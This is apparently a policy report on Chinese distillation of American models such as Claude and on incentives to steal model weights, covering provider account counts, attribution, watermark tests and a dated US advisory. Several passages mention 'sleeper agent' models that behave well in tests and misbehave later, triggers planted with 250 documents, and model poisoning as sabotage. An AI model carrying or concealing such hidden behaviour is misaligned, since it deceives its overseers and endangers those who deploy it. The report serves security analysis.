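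Measuring the benefit directly would require training a Chinese model twice, with and without the American models' answers. CNAS acknowledges that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take. It instead cites the companies' persistence as evidence, which suggests that they expect to gain more than they spend. But at $1.5 million for 100 billion tokens, even a modest improvement would justify the expense.

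### Lambert's assessment

Lambert estimated in February 2026 that MiniMax and Moonshot together had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens, and he thought using ten times as much would be reasonable. But he did not consider distillation crucial to how well the Chinese laboratories do post-training. Answers from a good teacher model sometimes make a student model worse for reasons that are hard to predict, so a developer has to do its own research to benefit from them.

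Lambert does agree with CNAS that distillation gives developers more compute, and calls it "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". His team used millions of hours of processor time on a government supercomputer, plus cloud credits, to make synthetic data for Olmo 3. Much of that work uses a model to refine large amounts of text into a few good examples. Chinese laboratories with more money than chips can buy this service through an American company's interface, which Lambert considers far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. His experience suggests that the figure of 0.5 per cent of R1's training compute may understate the help a developer gets from all its teacher models, since it covers only one company's use of Claude.

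By the summer, Lambert thought distillation was supplying less of a model's final performance than it had when developers did little reinforcement learning, when its share was large. He expects it to help most when a laboratory enters a field where it is well behind, such as the research-level physics tested in the CritPt benchmark. A few good examples can get the student model started, but the laboratory then has to do a great deal of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning.

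American agencies give distillation a much larger role. In a joint advisory in September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. Lambert would partly agree if they mean that the companies use other models' outputs throughout development, since he calls synthetic data possibly the most useful everyday method in the field. But the measurements so far don't support the stronger reading, that distillation accounts for most of their models' ability.

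Lambert has a stake in the debate because he builds open models partly from other models' outputs and fears that new rules would hurt such work. But he also describes a problem for anyone trying to measure a teacher model's contribution. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (2026), he imagines a developer that trains a small PDF-to-text program on GPT's answers, uses it to convert a huge number of documents, and trains a new model on the result. GPT helped to make the new model but may have written none of its training text.

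### Hiding the reasoning

A model trained on another model's answers usually learns more if it also sees the reasoning behind them. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on responses from smaller OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 3 per cent after training on questions and answers only, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on the models' reasoning. The reasoning helped much less on the harder MATH problems, where the model scored 11 per cent without it and 12 to 16 per cent with it.

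American companies therefore hide their models' full reasoning and show customers a summary. Allouah and colleagues found that a student model learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still learned something. Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries gave little lasting protection once the student had also gone through reinforcement learning, at least for small models doing mathematics. A company could reveal even less, but that would also hurt honest customers, such as mathematicians who need the steps of a proof. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, which suggests that hiding it at least makes distillers work harder.

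### Withholding the best models

A company can also keep its best models to itself or a few customers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation and sells the public Fable 5, which has the same weights but blocks more requests. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a more capable model, Model 2, in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company has no plans to release it. Customers can't buy Model 2's answers, but Anthropic could use them to train its next models. Lambert says that leading American companies already use unreleased models to train others.

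How much this slows a distiller depends partly on how well the best available model works as a teacher. *ActionOPD* found that the stronger of two teachers produced better students. But Lambert reports that developers of open reasoning models have struggled to benefit from the strongest teachers and have often done better with a smaller one. If that is common, distillers will lose less when a company withholds its best model. A Chinese developer can also learn from open-weight models, whose reasoning and token probabilities are visible. The investor Kevin Xu argues in Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* (2026) that losing access to the best American models would be a temporary setback. He thinks it would hurt independent laboratories most, since companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

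A company that withholds a model also loses the revenue from selling it, so it may prefer to withhold only one skill. Fable 5, for example, declines to answer many questions about hacking. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that these safeguards stopped a rival developer's attempt to use Fable to improve its own model's hacking ability.

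## Why a country short of chips would steal, and why it might not

Stealing weights or secret methods is riskier than buying a model's answers, because the operation can fail and the victim may find out who was behind it. A government or company has to weigh these risks against the expected gain, and a shortage of chips affects both.

### Running, learning and knowing

A thief can use a stolen model in three ways. It can run the model to serve customers or do other work. It can learn from the model, by studying how the developer built it or by training its own models on the output. It can also find out what the model can do, from which a government can learn what its rival's hackers or weapons designers may soon be able to do.

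The value of running the model depends most on compute. A country with a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth as many copies, but it loses somewhat less than nine-tenths of the value, because it gives those copies the most important tasks.

Testing what a rival's model can do takes little compute. Suppose an intelligence agency gives a stolen model 5,000 hard problems in hacking and biology and lets it use a million tokens on each, for a total of 5 billion. Even in the unfavourable case of the earlier illustration, 750 chips could produce those tokens in about eight days.

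Learning from stolen work takes some compute, but a shortage of compute can make that work more valuable. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim explains that a developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, so it has fewer insights, and serves fewer users, so it earns less money to buy its next chips. He calls stealing weights "a shortcut". Suppose an American laboratory uses 30,000 chips for a month to find out which of several training methods works. A Chinese laboratory with 3,000 chips for experiments would need ten months to do the same. Stealing the answer would save the Chinese laboratory those ten months, while an American rival with 30,000 chips would save the same amount of compute but only one month.

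A shortage of chips makes stolen methods more valuable only up to a point, because a thief still needs chips to use them. A country with hardly any would gain almost nothing. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no major AI project that could use them. China does have such projects, so its shortage probably makes stolen methods more valuable to it.

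### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula combines these gains with the risks:

expected gain = P × (R + L + K) − C − Q × S

R, L and K are the values of running, learning and knowing. P is the chance that the theft succeeds, C is the cost of the operation, Q is the chance that the victim identifies the thief, and S is the damage from retaliation. In the table, P and Q are both one half, C is 5 and S is 20. All the numbers are invented.

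| | Many chips | Few chips | Few chips, and a similar model is on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 60 | 6 | 2 |
| Learning | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Knowing | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Total if the theft succeeds | 80 | 36 | 12 |
| Total × chance of success | 40 | 18 | 6 |
| Operation and expected retaliation | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Expected gain | 25 | 3 | −9 |

The last column counts only what theft adds to what the thief could buy or download. In this example, the shortage of chips removes most of the gain but leaves theft just worth attempting. If a similar model is on the market, theft is not worth attempting. For a thief with few chips, the expected gain would also fall from 3 to −2 if retaliation did 30 points of damage instead of 20.

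A chip shortage can make retaliation for theft more painful, because the United States can refuse licences for some of the chips and overseas computing that Chinese companies still get. If Washington refused every licence, those companies would have fewer chips, but Washington could no longer deter theft by threatening to refuse licences.

### Lohn's testimony

Lohn, who leads a team at Georgetown University that studies AI and cybersecurity, testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 April that Chinese incentives to steal American AI were "mixed" (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). He thought that China had had little motive to do so until recently, but that this was changing.

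The best models have begun to give hackers a practical advantage, which is one reason to steal them. In 2025, XBow, a security company that uses AI to look for software flaws, reported more of them than any human on a major leaderboard of people who do this for rewards. Anthropic's Mythos also drew a lot of attention from security specialists. Anthropic did not sell it to the public, so Lohn reasoned that China would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

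The companies also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, and a spy could use such a list without running any model. Lohn said that Anthropic had not released its full list because it could not keep up with the volume. Software makers are also struggling to keep up, and their customers can take a long time to install a fix, so a stolen list could stay useful for months.

Lohn also saw a commercial motive. Weights, methods or chips taken from American companies would strengthen Chinese industry and weaken America's markets and influence. He expected theft in general to become more rewarding as companies reorganise their work around AI agents, because they are digitally recording knowledge that engineers used to carry in their heads. His example was the machines that print the most advanced chips. Stolen blueprints are not enough to build one, and keeping it running takes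 decades of experience. If companies record that experience for their agents, a thief could copy it along with the blueprints. The same would apply to an AI laboratory that recorded how its engineers keep large training runs going.

On the other side, Lohn described a country that is wary of American technology. China blocks American AI services, whose owners also refuse to serve it. It has promoted domestic chips even when this made its shortage worse, and the US commerce secretary had told the Senate a week earlier that China had not yet bought any of the chips Washington had newly allowed. (The House Select Committee on the CCP reported the same month that Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Both can be true, since a company can have approval and not yet have bought anything.)

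Chinese leaders may also fear that the United States would cut off access to a foreign system in a crisis, or that its makers had built in their own political views or hidden triggers. Lohn cited research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in a model. He also said that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product.

He thought the two countries had different goals. American companies want the most capable systems whatever the cost, hoping to replace much human work and build AI that improves itself. Chinese companies want their models to be widely used, and offer free ones that are good enough for many purposes. Beijing seems content with this. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that the government could stop companies from publishing their weights, and infers that because it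 hasn't, officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable.

These reasons for restraint are stronger against some kinds of theft than others. Fear of being cut off is a reason not to rent an American model, but nobody can switch off a stolen copy. A model with hidden triggers would be dangerous in a power grid or an army, but much less dangerous on an isolated computer where an agency only tests it. Distrust therefore reduces the value of putting a model to work more than the value of knowing what it can do.

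The race to win users is mainly a reason not to steal weights. A company that wins users by publishing its models could hardly publish a stolen one, because the original maker could compare the weights with its own. Distillation and stolen methods are more useful to such a company because they make it cheaper to build a good-enough model of its own. Lohn nonetheless said China was "certainly taking active steps" to acquire American expertise, hardware and models.

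### Cheaper routes and short leads

Buying a model's answers is much cheaper than espionage. The House committee found Chinese resellers offering access to Claude for a fraction of Anthropic's price. Buying answers also carries less legal risk. Lohn said it was uncertain whether distillation broke American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage, while hacking into a company to copy its weights is plainly illegal. Chinese developers can also download one another's open-weight models for free.

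A small gap between the two countries reduces the gain further. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind. A developer six months behind gains at most six months by stealing the leader's newest model. If the theft leaves it two months behind, a second theft can gain it at most two more, and the victim will have tightened its security in the meantime. This argument is persuasive for China's best laboratories as long as progress stays at its present speed. It would be weaker if AI began to speed up research, because two months could then matter as much as a year does now. It also doesn't apply to a smaller laboratory that could not train a comparable model for years.

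The gain from stealing a model can disappear quickly. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of Zhipu predicted China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of 2026, and that the think tank IAPS predicted February 2027. If those forecasts are right, someone who stole Mythos when it appeared in April would have had it eight to ten months before a Chinese equivalent, but a theft in December would have gained them two months at most.

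A country may also delay a theft because it expects only one chance. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies think they could steal an American model's weights "perhaps only once", since the victim would notice and improve its defences. Their leaders wonder whether to take the current model or wait for a better one and risk being shut out. Meanwhile, China keeps stealing algorithmic secrets, which is easier to do and harder to detect. If real intelligence services reason like this, the absence of a known theft of weights could reflect patience as much as lack of interest.

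### Punishment after exposure

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, a Shanghai start-up founded by Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer who copied Google's AI files. It also sanctioned the Beijing venture firm MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that this was the second use of a 2023 law on the theft of trade secrets, and the first against Chinese entities. The law requires sanctions on foreigners who commit or benefit from significant theft, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

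Such a penalty can hurt people other than the thief. MiraclePlus has backed some of China's most promising start-ups, two of which are considering listings in Hong Kong. It denies investing in Zhisuan and says it had no warning of the sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Other investors now have a reason to ask founders where their technology came from.

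But the punishment came late, since Ding had uploaded the files in 2022 and 2023, and his sentence was one year in prison. The House committee took the growing number of technology thefts as a sign that "deterrence is failing", partly because the rewards are high and export crimes are hard to prove. That is plausible, although more known cases could also mean investigators have become better at finding them.

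Sanctions deter theft only if companies that don't steal can expect to avoid them. The Chinese scholar Xiao argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that belief in Chinese theft increasingly shapes American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". A company that expects Washington to punish it either way has less reason not to steal.

Retaliation against a state could go much further than sanctions. After the theft in *AI 2027*, the American president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage China's leading AI developer, and both countries reposition their forces around Taiwan. The attacks do little immediate damage because the developer has already cut its main computers off from outside networks.

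China also has more technology of its own to protect than it used to. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported in July that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to the companies' models. In October, a week after the American sanctions, the Ministry of Commerce published draft rules that would let it bar foreigners who infringed Chinese trade secrets from investing, trading or working in China. A country with valuable secrets benefits from a norm against stealing them. This probably restrains China only weakly, since governments routinely protect their own secrets while spying on others.

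### Companies and intelligence services

A company and an intelligence service could look at the same American model and reach opposite decisions.

The company needs customers, investors and chips. To earn much from a stolen model, it would have to run the model on a large scale, and a chip shortage limits that use most. It would also have to hide the model's origin from its customers, and it could lose foreign business if the truth came out. Buying answers from American models gives it most of what it can use. Moonshot and Alibaba, which rely on data centres abroad, have more to lose from American penalties than Zhipu, which has been on the Entity List since January 2025 and works with Huawei on domestic systems.

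The intelligence service needs far fewer chips and has no foreign customers. It is clearly interested in American models. In September, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not claim that anyone had used them against China. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that Beijing privately feared a closed American model it could not access. A service that has to defend the country's networks against such a model would learn a great deal by testing it. None of this is evidence that the ministry has tried to steal one.

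States also have a motive to sabotage models, which most companies lack. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that China could tamper with models meant for American infrastructure or defence. Researchers have made "sleeper agent" models that appear harmless in tests and misbehave later. An intruder who planted such behaviour would not need chips to run the model, because the Americans would run it on their own.

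Chinese companies and the state would not automatically share what they stole. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with intelligence work, so the state could probably get whatever a company had. But an intelligence service that stole model weights would have good reason to keep them to itself, because every company that received a copy would increase the risk of exposure. The Stasi's secrecy similarly limited how much East German scientists could use what it obtained.

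The state can also encourage theft without ordering or even intending it. A programme that rewards people for bringing home valuable knowledge gives them a reason to steal it. Late in 2023 Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government, and wrote that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. He had told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

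China's motive to steal is weak evidence that any theft is coordinated. Mahmood (2026), in the advocacy paper *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, argues that China has turned to illegitimate means because "its weaknesses outstrip its abilities", and that people should see these as a coordinated campaign. The House committee called its report *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. A shortage of chips gives China a reason to steal, but it gives each Chinese company the same reason, so competing companies could behave alike without any plan. Beijing has also held companies back from buying American chips they wanted, so its interests and theirs sometimes differ.

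### What would change the balance

Withholding the best models from sale would do the most to make espionage attractive, because it removes the cheap alternative to theft and makes it much harder to learn what the models can do. Anthropic already has an unreleased model, Model 2. In June the White House ordered Anthropic to limit Mythos and Fable 5 to US citizens, partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a single unnamed source in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic withdrew both models. Two weeks later Washington let it supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Such a restriction keeps a dangerous tool away from most people, but it also gives a foreign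 intelligence service a stronger reason to break in. Selling a limited version reduces that incentive somewhat, since anyone can then test the model's general abilities.

Better defences against distillation also add to the incentive to steal. One of The Business Times' sources said that these defences had helped to delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5. A laboratory delayed in this way might turn to espionage, but it could take less risk by paying experts for data, using open-weight models or accepting a later release.

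Export controls both strengthen and weaken China's incentive to steal. With more chips, China could make better use of stolen weights, but it would also be more able to do its own research and would have more to lose if the supply stopped.

AI may also make the theft easier. Lohn described how a Chinese attacker linked about twenty AI models to attack real targets. The techniques were ordinary, but the system could keep trying them until it found a gap. He thought AI could greatly increase China's ability to break into networks, though in April he still called that risk "more hypothetical than realized".

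## Evidence of copying through ordinary access to the models

Most of the public evidence of distillation comes from American companies' logs of the requests that customers send to their models. The rest comes from Chinese research papers, the behaviour of Chinese models and American intelligence. A provider can fairly easily see that somebody is collecting answers in bulk. Identifying the company responsible is harder, and only someone who has seen that company's training data can be sure it trained a model on the answers.

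### What the providers counted

Anthropic has given the most detailed figures. On 23 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating a further 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Reuters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, gives the largest figures and covers seven Chinese companies.

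| Disclosure | Company | Period | Exchanges (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
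| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. The June figure overlaps with them, because 36 of the 45 days covered by the letter also fall in the May-to-July count for Alibaba. Anthropic's disclosures therefore total between 206 and 235 million exchanges.

The two Alibaba figures are hard to reconcile. The figures in the letter work out to an average of 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, about 23 million of the 151 million would have come before 6 June, and the other 128 million in the 56 days after it, at 2.3 million a day. Anthropic put the campaign's peak at nearly 3 million a day. Either the operators greatly increased their use just as Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed, in which case the growth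 in its figures partly reflects better detection.

OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek go back further, to early 2025. OpenAI said then that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and DeepSeek was one of the companies it investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and of "new, obfuscated methods" for evading its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Google disclosed an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini the same month, Lawfare reported. Mahmood testified to Congress in April that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies of distilling their models.

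Several companies have reported similar conduct, each from its own logs. They are rivals and might welcome seeing one another caught exaggerating, but they all benefit if the US government acts against Chinese competitors. Outsiders can't check the companies' counts of the exchanges because the logs are private and contain customers' data.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of the amount of training data. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 190 million exchanges would contain 190 billion tokens. If each contained 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed for MiniMax, the total would be 1.9 trillion.

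### From an account to a company

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese customers of every kind reach it through resellers, who open large numbers of accounts under false identities. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. The network an account belongs to doesn't show which company the account serves. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it has to attribute each request separately and could get some wrong.

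Anthropic says it made its February attributions with high confidence. It relied on internet addresses, technical data attached to requests, features of the infrastructure and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and the data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. These matches are strong evidence of who was using Claude but weaker evidence of why, since a researcher at an AI company may want Claude's help with ordinary programming.

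The purpose is clearer from the content of the requests. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful mainly as training material. They also asked for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. DeepSeek would want these to meet Chinese censorship rules, but so would its domestic competitors.

Anthropic reported that the timing of MiniMax's requests matched the company's public product plans. It also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The match with MiniMax's plans is better evidence than the quick switch. Programmers who want the best available tool also switch quickly, but ordinary customers would have no reason to follow another company's release schedule.

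Some of the September evidence is more direct. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had been passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. DeepSeek did something similar to selected customers who used its models through certain coding tools. When a request addressed to Kimi reaches Anthropic, Moonshot is the obvious suspect. A middleman who sold access to "Kimi" but secretly supplied Claude could produce the same pattern, but would have little reason to substitute a more expensive model unless he was using stolen credentials to get it for free.

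### Use that is not distillation

A small campaign could be benchmarking rather than copying, since AI companies routinely test their rivals' models to compare them with their own. A company that ran 30 benchmarks of 1,000 questions each, with five attempts at every question, would send 150,000 requests, which equals DeepSeek's total in February. Benchmarking can't account for MiniMax's 13 million requests, and it would not explain why DeepSeek asked for the reasoning behind answers that already existed.

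Programming with AI agents is a better alternative explanation for large numbers of requests. An agent that writes software may send hundreds of requests to complete one task. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about one per account every 100 seconds, day and night. A coding agent can keep up that pace, though a person can't. American agencies tell providers to look for warning signs such as continuous use and new accounts that quickly reach their limits, but these are also better evidence of automation than of distillation.

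Anthropic itself describes a good deal of use other than distillation. Alibaba's staff used Claude to build the company's internal infrastructure and to research model architecture. That probably broke Anthropic's rules and may have helped Alibaba considerably, but it is different from training another model on Claude's answers. Zhipu used most of its 3 million exchanges over ten days to clean up reasoning it had already collected. This is part of distillation, but it produces much less new training material than one might expect from the number of exchanges.

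Relaying requests to Claude could serve two purposes, collecting training data and saving compute. Anthropic found that Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. Moonshot also did not have to answer the relayed requests with its own chips, which could appeal to a company short of compute for serving customers even if it kept none of the answers. But the volume Anthropic described, about 30,000 requests a day, would not have saved a large company much compute.

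Alibaba's use of Claude is the hardest case to explain innocently. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's system added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, saved the results, and converted them into data for supervised fine-tuning. An ordinary customer has no need for a pipeline like that. Anthropic also says the data helped to train three generations of Qwen models, but it did not publish the evidence linking the pipeline to the finished models.

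The counts are therefore too low in some respects and too high in others. They leave out traffic that Anthropic failed to detect or attribute, and transcripts that Chinese companies bought from resellers. SenseTime used such transcripts, and Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reselling business through a shell company to collect its own. But the counts also include programming, relayed requests and failed attempts to extract reasoning. In one experiment, Claude refused to reveal its reasoning in the vast majority of over 12,000 requests.

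Anthropic has commercial reasons both for and against exaggerating how much its models are copied. It supports export controls on China and has cited distillation as a further reason for them, so large numbers help it argue for the controls in Washington. But Osmonbekov (2026) linked its dispute with Alibaba to whether a frontier developer can defend its lead, a question investors face before a stock-market listing. A company about to sell shares would not normally want buyers to think that a rival can copy its product through fake accounts.

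### What Chinese researchers have published

Attribution is not a problem with published documents, because their authors sign them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. The results appeared on 17 November in outlets including Khaleej Times (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

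In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training small Qwen models. A February 2026 paper by Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan describes a small model that learned to coordinate AI agents by training on plans written by GPT-4o.

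These papers show that Chinese developers, including Alibaba, have trained models on American models' answers and said so openly. This undercuts any blanket denial, but it also makes the practice look more like ordinary research than espionage. The known cases are also small. At their peak, Alibaba's operators sent Claude as many requests in about five minutes as the first Shanghai dataset has examples. A company is unlikely to publish a paper about a campaign it ran through fraudulent accounts, so such papers cannot confirm or refute Anthropic's much larger figures.

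DeepSeek's own account of R1 is less conclusive. Mahmood cites a paper in which the company described using external data to improve the model. Such data could include American models' answers but could also come from many other sources.

### Models that call themselves Claude

A distilled model's outputs may reveal which model it was trained to imitate. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, users noticed that it sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* treated this as a sign that Moonshot had trained it on data from Anthropic.

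Kimi might identify itself as Claude for other reasons. People post their conversations with Claude online, and developers that collect web pages for pre-training will collect some of them. Developers also train on public datasets and on one another's open-weight models, so a habit of Claude's could reach Kimi through a third company's model. And if Moonshot was already relaying requests to Claude in January, some users who asked "Kimi" its name may have been talking to Claude. Testers can rule out this last possibility by running Kimi's published weights on their own computers.

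A model calling itself Claude is stronger evidence of distillation if undistilled models rarely make the same mistake. Suppose that 90 per cent of models trained on answers bought from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, and so do 30 per cent of models exposed to Claude's conversations only through web data. Someone who thought a model equally likely to be either kind should, on seeing it make the mistake, raise the probability of distillation from 50 to 75 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the other models made the mistake, the probability would rise to 99 per cent. These figures are invented, and a proper test would estimate the real ones from models whose training data is known.

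A model's failure to name its teacher proves even less, because developers can delete the word "Claude" from their data with a simple search or train the model to give its proper name. Asking a model to identify itself is therefore likely to catch only careless distillers.

Statistical resemblance is harder to erase. A tester can compare which words two models prefer, how they lay out their answers, or which unusual mistakes they share. Shared mistakes are the most informative, because two good models should give the same correct answer to a sum whether or not one copied the other. The tester also needs a control group of unrelated models, which can resemble each other because all developers train on much of the same web text and reward similar styles.

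A provider can also plant a mark in its model's output. For example, it could use a secret rule to divide the possible tokens at each step into two equal groups, and make its model choose one group slightly more often. Ordinary text would use the favoured group half the time. If a student model learned a weak form of this bias and used the group 51 per cent of the time, 10,000 tokens would contain 100 more favoured tokens than expected, only twice the normal random variation of 50. In 90,000 tokens the excess would be 900, six times the normal variation of 150 and too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

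Bessent's claim in July that "watermarks" were turning up in Chinese models could refer to planted marks or just to similarities in the models' output. Publishing a test that others could repeat on open-weight models would make the claim much more persuasive, though it might also help distillers remove the marks. Even a perfect test would show only that the student model had learned from the teacher model's text, not whether the developer took that text through fake accounts, bought it from a reseller or found it online.

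### The agencies' advisory and its dates

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its foreign brand, Z.ai), and lists the models each company used and what it was trying to improve.

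The agencies' conclusions are not wholly independent of the providers', because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. But the agencies must have had other sources too, since they accuse StepFun, which does not appear in Anthropic's counts, and list models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They may have combined reports from several companies with their own intelligence. A public advisory of this kind normally omits secret sources, so readers can only check whether its details are consistent.

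The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train "R1 and V3". But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed, so most of them could not have been used to train the original releases.

| American models on the list | Public release | Earliest DeepSeek models they could have helped |
|---|---|---|
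| GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini" (presumably GPT-4o mini) | March 2023 to July 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | The V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, "GPT-4 Nano" (presumably GPT-4.1 nano), Claude Sonnet 4 | March to May 2025 | The R1 update of late May 2025, though only just for Sonnet 4 |
| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | July and August 2025 | V3.1 of late August 2025, though only just for GPT-5 |
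| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | V3.2, whose final version came out in December 2025 |

Nine of the twelve models on the list came out too late for DeepSeek to have distilled them for its original models. The agencies may have meant the whole series of models that DeepSeek sold under those names, which would make every entry possible. But Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 would still not fit the period the agencies gave, because they came out after mid-2025 and DeepSeek could not have distilled them by then.

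The agencies wrote that DeepSeek was after reasoning abilities, but their list also oddly omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious candidate at the time. None of the three listed models old enough to have been used for the original R1 was a reasoning model. The advisory therefore gives little support to the popular story that DeepSeek built the first R1 by copying o1's reasoning, which OpenAI hid from customers anyway.

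Other entries raise similar doubts. The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, the month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The dates would again fit a later version of M2. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, but OpenAI published that open-weight model for others to download and build on, so using it hardly belongs in a list of malicious acts.

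These errors look like the result of merging several reports without checking the dates. Most of the list still fits a campaign that continued through 2025, and the errors don't show that the companies are innocent. But they do make the advisory an unreliable source on which American model helped which Chinese one.

### Five weeks with Fable 5

The agencies also wrote that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, about five weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5. For part of that time, Fable's answers were hard for anyone to get because the model came under restrictions on 12 June, within days of its launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

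Moonshot could not have fitted K3's pre-training into the time that remained. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it uses 100 billion of them for each token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, then at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pre-training would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 52 days on 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Moonshot would have had to start before Fable 5 went on sale, and post-training still had to follow.

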